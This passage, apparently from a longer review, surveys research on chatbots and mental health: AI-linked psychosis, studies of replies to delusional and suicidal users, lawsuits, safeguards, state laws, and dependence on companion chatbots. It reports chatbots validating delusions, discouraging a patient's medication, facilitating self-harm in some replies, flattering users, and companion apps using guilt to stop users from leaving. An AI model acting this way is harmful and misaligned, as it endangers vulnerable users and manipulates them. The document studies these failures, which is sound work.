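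### Whether the chatbot caused the illness

Delusions have long featured the technology of their time. Psychiatrists were describing patients who believed a machine was controlling them as early as 1919, and later patients had similar delusions about radio and television. A chatbot could therefore be the subject of a delusion without having caused it or made it worse. To judge whether the chatbot contributed, doctors need to know whether the delusion or the chatbot use came first, and what else might have played a role.

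*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication. He began spending long evenings with a chatbot only after that, so the chatbot can't have started his illness, though it may have got in the way of his recovery.

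*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a transcript of a patient's conversation with ChatGPT. The patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine at a recreational event, then slept about five hours in six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and should be studied. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, told him "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next". When he asked about mania, it suggested that his willingness to seek help counted against the diagnosis.

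Shah and Morrin think the drugs are more likely than the chatbot to have caused his illness. There is better evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment. It discouraged him from taking an antipsychotic, and he cited its advice when he refused the medication in the emergency department. Doctors later detained him, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He improved over the following weeks, but he had also stopped taking drugs, started sleeping and received treatment. The chatbot had also given him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

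A chatbot seems most likely to have caused psychosis when the person had never been psychotic before. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman with no such history who, during immersive chatbot use, developed the delusion that she was in contact with a dead relative through ChatGPT. But she had also been short of sleep and taking medication, and according to PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*, nobody can say whether the chatbot, the sleep loss or the medication was responsible.

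Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases. The search also found 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, such as for company or to understand their symptoms. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so these numbers can't show how common either outcome is.

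A similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* classified 28 of them as having AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of having used a chatbot, so a count of "AI delusions" can easily include people whom no chatbot influenced.

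Of the 28 with AI psychosis, 18 fell into the "amplifier" category, meaning the chatbot had mostly reinforced distorted ideas. For 17 of them it was a first psychotic episode. One possible reason is that people are most open to a chatbot's influence while a delusion is still forming. Another is that first episodes tend to affect young people, who use chatbots more. Most of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but chatbot use was growing quickly then anyway.

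Psychiatrists have also seen a few cases linked to violence. In 2025, a Sacramento psychiatrist evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges and found that chatbots had intensified two people's delusions before the crimes, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026).

On this evidence, chatbots most likely worsened delusions in most of the cases that doctors have examined closely, and may have caused them in a few. The distinction can matter less to the patient than it might seem, because someone with a passing suspicion may never need hospital care unless something reinforces it.

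### How common these conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates. The last column multiplies each percentage by 800 million, roughly the number of weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
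| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These groups overlap, so the numbers shouldn't be added together. The first two rows also don't measure whether ChatGPT contributed to the problem. Around one in 300 people worldwide has schizophrenia, so if ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, more than two million of them would have it even if ChatGPT had no effect. The figures don't show that ChatGPT is harmless either, because it could be making many of these people worse.

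Detection errors could also distort the estimate. Suppose that 400,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that OpenAI's system detects 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 320,000 people correctly and about 240,000 by mistake. The total would match OpenAI's 560,000, although more than four in ten of the people flagged would have shown no such signs. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

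Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The models looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

Anthropic found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. In some of the severe cases, the chatbot answered claims of persecution or divine identity with words like "CONFIRMED". But the category also includes replies that invent information, so the figure isn't a count of delusions. It also can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.07%, because OpenAI counted people and Anthropic counted conversations.

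In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. They regard this figure as a minimum because many people never come back to report what they did. It doesn't measure how many beliefs Claude caused, since some users would have acted on the same theory anyway.

Risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. The overall rate therefore understates the risk for people who use a chatbot for personal matters. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to others, so satisfaction ratings won't reliably reveal the problem.

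### How chatbots respond to delusions

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025), an early study by Moore and other researchers, tested whether language models could follow good practice in therapy. The models, which included GPT-4o, expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. Larger and newer models had the same problems. The researchers conclude that language models shouldn't replace therapists but could have other roles in clinical care.

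For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 messages that a person with psychotic symptoms might send and matched each with an ordinary message of similar length and style. They sent every message once to each of three versions of ChatGPT, and clinicians who didn't know which version had replied rated the answers.

All three versions responded much less appropriately to the psychotic messages than to the ordinary ones. The odds of a less appropriate rating were about 26 times as high with the free version and about 8 times as high with the paid version of GPT-5, according to Dolan's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (2026). Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) quotes odds 43 times as high for the free version, from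 an analysis of each version separately.

Odds ratios make differences sound larger than they are. If 5% of replies to ordinary messages were poor, an odds ratio of 8 would mean that about 30% of replies to psychotic messages were poor, and a ratio of 26 would mean about 58%, which are still bad results. The free version matters most because the great majority of ChatGPT's users don't pay, and people at risk of psychosis are more likely to have low incomes.

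Single messages are an easier test than weeks of conversation. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic one, replaying 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions. After each user message, a different model replied in place of the original chatbot, and a language model judged the reply. The table shows how often replies contained delusional material, which includes claims to be sentient, and how often they facilitated self-harm or violence, each measured in conversations chosen to test for it.

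| Model | Delusional material | Facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies in the logs | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Under 1% |

The original replies are a misleading baseline because the researchers picked these stretches of conversation for their harmful replies. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals, did far better when asked again. GPT-4o's second attempt is a fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4 still produced less than a third as much delusional material. Developers can clearly reduce the problem, but newer models weren't always better, since GPT-4o produced more delusional material than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

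Chatbots responded less safely to suicidal thoughts in longer conversations. The rate at which they failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Short safety tests may therefore underestimate the risk to the people who talk to a chatbot most.

### Suicidal users and the lawsuits

The 19 people in the chat-log study sent 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Moore and colleagues found that the chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings after 66.2% of these messages, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. They handled violent thoughts worse, discouraging violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% and 33.3%.

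These numbers are small and come mostly from GPT-4o. They also don't show what the users did next, or what they would have done without a chatbot. Families have asked courts to decide the second question in individual cases.

Megan Garcia sued the companion platform Character.AI and Google in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others. The settlements left undecided whether the chatbots had caused the alleged harm. Character.AI had by then announced that it would stop offering open-ended chats to under-18s.

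In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in another.

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, alleging harms that included suicide, delusions and addiction. A month later, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The lawsuits may reveal internal documents that researchers can't otherwise obtain, but they are a poor guide to how common such deaths are, because families don't sue over crises that a chatbot helped someone survive.

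### Whether the safeguards work

In its October 2025 update, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's referrals to crisis helplines, routed sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It also retrained the model with help from more than 170 clinicians. In difficult test conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI estimates that replies that fall short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common in actual use.

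Shen and colleagues, by contrast, found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4o and the paid version of GPT-5. Their study used different messages and a different rating scale, and at least two newer versions of ChatGPT had come out by the time it was published. The clinicians working with OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a good reply.

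OpenAI also reports over 95% reliability in long conversations, but its published long-conversation test used requests for self-harm instructions. A model can refuse all of those requests and still fail to discourage someone who says he wants to die, so OpenAI's figure doesn't necessarily contradict the decline that Moore and colleagues measured in their replayed conversations.

All of these measure the chatbot's replies. OpenAI hasn't reported how many people rang a helpline after a referral, or whether they were safer a week later. A referral may do little for someone who has already tried the helpline or is afraid of being taken to hospital.

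Human review could catch what automatic systems miss, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it would send some conversations involving a risk of physical harm to human reviewers. But if a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI would need about 5,000 full-time reviewers for that alone. Review could also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot, since many confide in one because they think no one is listening. Human review is more practical for a small purpose-built service such as Kai, which had a support team on call.

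Doctors can help by asking patients about their chatbot use, which takes little effort. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* suggests asking how and why patients use AI, how attached they are to it, and how it affects their daily life and their sense of what is real. Researchers haven't yet shown that such questions prevent crises, but in Shah and Morrin's case a doctor who didn't ask would have missed one reason the patient was refusing his medication.

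Companies could test the feedback loop without putting anyone at extra risk. When conversations start to look delusional, they could randomly assign half of the users to a version of the chatbot that no longer bases its replies on its own earlier delusional ones. If those users sent fewer delusional messages than the others, that would be much stronger evidence of causation than any chat log, and it would show that the change works as a safeguard.

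### Regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating illness. Companies don't market general-purpose chatbots for this use, so ChatGPT has largely escaped these rules even though people use it for support. An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. At the time, the agency hadn't authorised any such device.

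Several states have acted more directly, including these three:

| State | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | Nobody may offer therapy through AI without a licensed professional. Therapists may use AI for administrative and other supporting tasks. |
| New York | November 2025 | Companion chatbots must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must regularly remind users that they aren't human. |
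| California | January 2026 | Companion chatbots must have a published protocol for suicidal content, with extra protections for children. People harmed by a violation can sue. |

Since January 2026, California has also barred AI systems from implying that they are licensed health professionals. From July 2027, companion chatbot operators there must report each year on their crisis referrals. Those reports could provide some of the missing evidence, especially if researchers can compare them with what happened to users.

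Oddly, the Illinois law restricts products sold as therapy, the ones researchers have tested most carefully, but doesn't stop people from using ChatGPT for emotional support. The New York and California laws are better aimed at the dangerous conversations, but telling users that a chatbot isn't human won't help much if their delusions are about something else, such as their neighbours.

### What restrictions could take away

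Many people who confide in a chatbot can't afford a therapist or are waiting months to see one. If a law or a cautious company stops the chatbot from discussing distress, they may be left without support. The trials found a small average benefit, and in Mexico severe symptoms became less common among women who had the app. A safeguard that prevented a few crises by taking support away from millions could do more harm than good.

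Refusing to talk about suicide could itself be harmful. Moore and colleagues note that discussing suicidal thoughts can help patients if the listener responds sensitively. Someone who finally types that he wants to die and gets only a phone number may conclude that he can't talk about it even with a chatbot.

This argument is strong against blanket bans but weak against crisis protocols, because a protocol needn't end the conversation. A chatbot can give a crisis line's number, ask whether the person is safe and keep listening. The argument is also weaker for people with psychosis or mania. Some trials excluded them, and the main danger for them is the agreement that other users find comforting. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, urges caution for anyone with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, according to Aarhus University. Stopping chatbot use during an episode, as Shah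 and Morrin's patient did, seems a reasonable precaution for these people, even without proof that the chatbot is to blame.

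## Dependence on chatbots and its effect on human relationships

Delusions and crises affect few users, but anyone who confides in a chatbot could come to rely on it. Suppose a man talks to one every night and finds after a year that he has stopped calling his brother, or that he can't answer an awkward email without its help. The chatbot would then have created a new constraint, so the fourth premise would fail in his case. The third would also fail if he felt better only while he had the chatbot.

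In trials lasting up to four weeks, chatbots have slightly changed whom people want to confide in, and perhaps how satisfied they are with the people around them. There is less evidence that chatbots reduce the time people spend with others, and very little on how many users can't stop using them.

### What counts as dependence

Dependence means relying on a chatbot in a way that the user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces their own judgement or other people. In everyday speech and much of the research, the word refers to four different things.

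| | What it means | Example | Dependence by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Talking to a chatbot often or for a long time | An hour of chat every evening | No |
| Attachment | An emotional bond with a particular chatbot | Wanting to tell it good news first | No |
| Loss of control | Carrying on despite harm and attempts to stop | Deleting the app on Sunday and reinstalling it on Tuesday | Yes |
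| Displacement | The chatbot takes over what the user did alone or with other people | No longer asking a friend for advice | Yes |

*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* makes a similar distinction, using "dependence" only for impaired control or harm to a person's functioning. Hours of use are a poor guide to either. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people can use a chatbot equally often, one for casual enjoyment and the other as a main way of managing their emotions.

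In psychology, attachment means something stricter than fondness. A child who is attached to a parent stays close, goes to the parent for comfort, protests separation, and uses the parent as a secure base from which to explore. Someone who turns to a chatbot when upset shows only part of this pattern. If the chatbot also served as a secure base, its users should become bolder with other people.

Questionnaires often don't capture these differences. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, many measures of AI dependence are adapted from scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction, and some may confuse emotional dependence with needing a tool. An accountant whose office relies on ChatGPT might feel anxious without it for the same reason she would feel anxious without email.

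Attachment scales can also combine different things in one score. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, a 2026 editorial, describes a 15-item scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 people. One of its three parts measures emotional closeness, and another measures displacement, the use of AI in place of human contact. A study that reported only the total score couldn't show whether a user felt close to a chatbot or was using it to replace people.

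### Whether people lose control of their use

Many researchers treat problematic chatbot use as a behavioural addiction, like compulsive gambling. Some apply the DSM's criteria for such addictions to generative AI, but there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, according to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review.

Researchers at Drexel University analysed 318 posts by teenagers and found all six components of behavioural addiction, as Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports. The components are:

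- conflict, or wanting to continue while feeling bad about overuse
- salience, a growing attachment to the bots in place of people
- withdrawal, or feeling sad, anxious or incomplete without them
- tolerance, or needing more and more use to feel satisfied
- relapse, or going back days or weeks after trying to stop
- mood modification, or using the bots to relieve stress or loneliness

This suggests that some teenagers struggle to stop using chatbots. However, the researchers found the six components across all the posts together, and any one teenager may have described only one or two. Using a chatbot to improve one's mood is also a weaker sign of lost control than relapse or conflict, since people use music that way too. People who post about struggling with a chatbot aren't typical users, so the posts can't show how common the problem is.

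If many regular users were addicted, taking chatbots away should upset them. Losing access didn't noticeably upset the ChatGPT users who went without AI for two weeks or the Mexican women who lost most of the Mindsurf app, but few people in either group seem to have used a chatbot for company. People who can't do without a chatbot might also refuse to join a study that could take it away.

### The 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI

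In the trial most often cited on dependence, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. Three groups typed, three spoke to a chatbot with a neutral voice, and three spoke to one with an expressive voice. In each set of three, one group got a daily prompt on a personal topic, one got a daily prompt on a non-personal topic, and one could talk about anything.

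Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four. The first version of their paper, from March 2025, reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness. Articles that cite the trial in favour of voice chatbots may therefore be relying on a result the team no longer reports.

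The trial also found that people who chose to use ChatGPT more, whichever group they were in, tended to be lonelier, spend less time with others, and show more dependence and problematic use. This is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation but not the amount. People who were already lonely may have talked to ChatGPT more.

The lack of differences between the randomised groups doesn't prove that chatbots are safe. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't detect a harm common to all nine groups. With roughly 330 people for each type of conversation, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a difference of 0.10, the size of the fall in loneliness after two weeks without AI. According to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a much larger four-week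 experiment with more than 12,000 French adults suggests that chatbot conversations may leave people lonelier.

The final sample also included fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded anyone who missed too many daily tasks, hardly used the chatbot or skipped a survey. People who disliked the conversations were probably more likely to drop out, and people whose lives became difficult during the month may have been too.

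### Whom people want to confide in

Before and after the 28 days, the same participants had said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could say yes to both. Shi and colleagues later analysed their answers.

| Type of conversation | Would choose an AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
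| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Preference for AI rose significantly more in the personal and open-ended groups than in the non-personal group. Preference for a human fell significantly more only in the personal group.

The rise in preference for AI may be harmless. People who had never considered telling ChatGPT about a family problem may have tried it and found it somewhat useful. The fall in preference for humans is harder to explain this way, because anyone who liked the chatbot could have kept choosing humans too. Still, more than seven in ten of those who had personal conversations would choose a human afterwards, far more than would choose an AI.

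The table needs to be read with caution because the groups already differed before the trial, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, random assignment would very rarely produce a gap that large. Selective dropout may have caused it, since people uneasy about discussing their lives with a machine had more reason to leave the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but that wouldn't fully correct for selective dropout.

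The trial also measured what people said they would choose rather than whom they later confided in. Fang and colleagues found that the type of conversation made no significant difference to how much people socialised. Preferences can change well before behaviour does, so four weeks may be too short to see a change in behaviour.

The shift was larger with some kinds of conversation. Participants whose chatbot validated their feelings one standard deviation more often than average had about twice the odds of choosing an AI afterwards. Those whose chatbot expressed more empathy had about half the odds of choosing a human. These are also correlations, and people who were already coming to like ChatGPT probably told it things that called for sympathy.

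### Agreeable chatbots and satisfaction with other people

Ibrahim and colleagues tested more directly whether a sycophantic chatbot affects how people see their friends and family. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

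All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, while the challenging one questioned them and offered counterarguments. The neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and a second step removed any remaining validation from its replies.

The table compares people who had the sycophantic chatbot with those who had the neutral one.

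| Measure | Sycophantic | Neutral | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact (1 to 7) | 5.51 | 5.70 | 0.20 |
| How much more understood they felt by people than by the chatbot (points) | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Preference for people over the chatbot for advice | 0.37 points smaller | – | 0.19 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference | – | 0.03 |
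| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | – | 0.08 |

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (by 0.19 points), although they saw others just as much. Ibrahim and colleagues used a mediation analysis to find out why. About 0.08 points of the difference, or 41%, was associated with a narrower gap between how well people felt others understood them and how well they felt the chatbot did. The rest of the difference wasn't statistically significant.

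Feeling understood by the chatbot didn't by itself explain the lower satisfaction, so the researchers think people were comparing the people in their lives with the chatbot. A husband who half-listens while cooking, for example, may seem a worse listener to his wife if a chatbot responded to everything she said that morning.

The comparison is plausible, but the analysis can't confirm it because nobody randomly assigned the size of the gap. Someone who had a bad week with her friends would feel less satisfied with them and less understood by them, which would narrow the gap whatever the chatbot did.

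The effect is also small. A difference of 0.19 points is equivalent to about one person in five rating their social life a point lower and nobody else changing. Average satisfaction was well above the middle of the scale in both groups. The people without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, not the weekly ones that measured satisfaction, so the result doesn't show that sycophantic chatbots are worse for satisfaction than having no chatbot.

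Even small effects would matter across hundreds of millions of users, especially if they grew over time, but they could also fade as the novelty wore off. In this study, the main effects were no stronger among people with weaker social networks.

A separate experiment with 592 people suggests how chatbots might begin to displace conversations with other people. Each person discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, then thought about raising it with someone they would normally ask. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). For the man hiding his debts from his wife, that feeling would be a setback, because he still would not have told her.

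Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the sycophantic chatbot made people think worse of those they had quarrelled with. In an experiment with 1,099 people, it didn't lead them to blame the other person more than the neutral chatbot did after one conversation. This makes it more likely that the critical replies caused part of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' conflict experiments.

Users may not avoid sycophancy if they have the choice. When 500 people tried all three chatbots, unlabelled, for three turns each, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that its advice was the most useful. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice the most objective. A three-turn trial favours the chatbot that makes the best first impression, so some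 people might choose differently after a month.

### Chatbots that know the user

Many chatbots now use information from earlier conversations, which might make users more attached to them and reliant on them. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, part of the company that makes Gemini, tested this in their five-day study of relationship advice, published in September 2026. They randomly assigned the 992 participants to a chatbot that had a summary of their previous conversations, one that had a profile based on a long questionnaire, or one that had no information about them.

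Personalisation had no significant effect on closeness. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, by about 0.6 points over the five days, but the rise was similar in all three groups. Familiarity with the chatbot seems to have mattered more than personalisation, although a few days of memories may be too little to create much of a bond.

To measure over-reliance, the researchers had people think of unusual uses for a household object with an AI's help. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, but some of the AI's suggestions were impossible. Those who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. The task is a fair test of whether people stop checking what a chatbot tells them, but it is very different from a personal decision such as whether to leave a partner.

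More worryingly, participants whose chatbot either had no personalisation or remembered them became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile didn't become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that using a file of personal data makes a chatbot seem more obviously like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person.

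That explanation is only a guess. The advantage over the non-personalised group was statistically significant for experts but not for friends. Every group also used a chatbot, and five days of thinking about strained relationships could make people warier of asking others for advice, whether or not they discussed those relationships with an AI.

By the end of the week, participants also found it more acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot or tell it intimate things. If that happened across a society, confiding in a chatbot could become less embarrassing, but friends could also start to expect each other to take their troubles to a chatbot.

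### Design that prolongs use

People can talk to a chatbot for as long as they like unless its developer sets limits, whereas friends get tired and therapists end the session after an hour. Companies that earn money from engagement have a reason not to set those limits. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research by Karen Shen and colleagues, who think chatbot design may contribute to addictive use because a chatbot can grant almost any request instantly and with little effort.

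With Dongwook Yun, Shen also examined the interfaces of popular chatbots for features that might encourage addiction, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*. Some features, such as notifications that bring people back, are familiar from other apps. Others are more particular to chatbots. For example, a user who dislikes a reply can ask for another and get something slightly different, which gives them a reason to keep trying.

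Companion chatbots sometimes send replies that pressure people not to leave. Julian De Freitas, whose experiments found that a companion chatbot eased loneliness within minutes, is also critical of the industry. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them used what he calls "emotional manipulation tactics" when users were about to leave, Harvard D3 reports. Some replies made the user feel guilty, while others implied that the user wasn't free to leave. These tactics could work particularly well on people who feel responsible for a companion that seems to have feelings.

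There is also some randomised evidence that a chatbot's design affects users' attachment to it. Akbulut and colleagues note that in the four-week UK trial of warm and cold chatbots, those that sought a relationship with users had some effect on attachment. The same trial found almost no benefit for loneliness, so users seem to have become attached without getting much of what people want from a bond.

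Designers could also have a chatbot encourage the user to contact someone supportive when it detects an emotional conversation, as Shi and colleagues suggest. This would be simple to add, but a reminder after every sad message would soon become easy to ignore. A specific question, such as whether the user's sister knows about the problem, would probably be more effective.

### When a companion changes or disappears

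In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed its erotic role play, and many users found that a companion they saw as a partner now turned them down. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* reports that users expressed grief, anger and distress on Reddit, and likens these reactions to withdrawal. General-purpose chatbots can provoke similar feelings. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many ChatGPT users objected that the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days.

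*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of how people react when companion AIs change or disappear. Parasocial grief is grief over losing a one-sided relationship, such as a fan's with a singer.

Distress at losing a chatbot shows that it mattered to someone, but not that they were addicted to it, just as grief for a friend or pet isn't evidence of a disorder. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* suggests looking instead at whether a person repeatedly struggles to adapt and whether this disrupts their life for a long time. The editorial presents this pattern as a hypothesis to test, not as an established syndrome.

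These episodes do show that even a healthy attachment carries a risk, because a company can change a companion's personality overnight, for good or bad reasons, without giving the user a say. The GPT-4o case is particularly awkward because some of the agreeableness that users missed had also made the model dangerous for people with delusions. Keeping such a model available forever would be wrong, but advance notice and a gradual change would give people time to adjust.

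### When reliance becomes a constraint

People also rely on friends and therapists, and we usually think they are better off for it. A man who calls his sister before every big decision doesn't necessarily lack judgement. According to a systematic review summarised by SMU, a university in Singapore, AI companionship has benefits such as emotional support, enjoyment and personal development, and risks such as emotional dependence and the displacement of human relationships.

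The Mindsurf trial in Mexico is the best evidence that support from a chatbot needn't lead to dependence. By the last week only a tenth of the women were still opening the app, but most of the benefit remained. Therapy usually aims for a similar result, leaving patients able to manage alone. But Mindsurf taught exercises that people could do without the app, whereas a companion chatbot mainly offers company, which users have only while they are using it.

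The first of two invented users is a lorry driver who spends most nights alone in his cab and talks to a companion chatbot for an hour after he parks. He is fond of it and would be sad to lose it. He still rings his daughter every Sunday, and when he visits her for a fortnight he hardly opens the app. Last month he asked his boss for a shorter route, after the chatbot helped him work out how to ask.

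A trainee solicitor uses ChatGPT for about ten minutes a day and feels no attachment to it. She pastes in messages from her friends, asks what they really mean, and sends back whatever it writes. She used to answer them herself. One evening when ChatGPT was down, she left a friend's invitation unanswered because she no longer trusted her own wording.

The trainee's reliance has become a constraint, although a questionnaire about hours of use and affection for the chatbot would flag the driver instead. She can no longer do something she could do a year ago, and her friends are now partly corresponding with a chatbot. She might not notice, because her friends respond well to every reply.

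A person can depend on something without being constrained by it, though. Many people can't read without glasses, but glasses let them read more. Whether a chatbot constrains someone should therefore be judged against what they could do if they had never had it. If the trainee had always been too anxious to answer her friends, ChatGPT would have made her freer, even if she still needed it every day. But she would be relying on something its maker can alter or withdraw, which is a good reason to practise writing the occasional reply herself.

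This comparison is hardest to make for teenagers. An adult who has a chatbot write her messages can at least remember writing them herself, but someone who has relied on one since the age of 13 may never have learned to write them. The 28-day trial and the studies of sycophancy and personalisation provide little evidence about people who start that young, because none lasted longer than four weeks and their participants were mostly or entirely adults.
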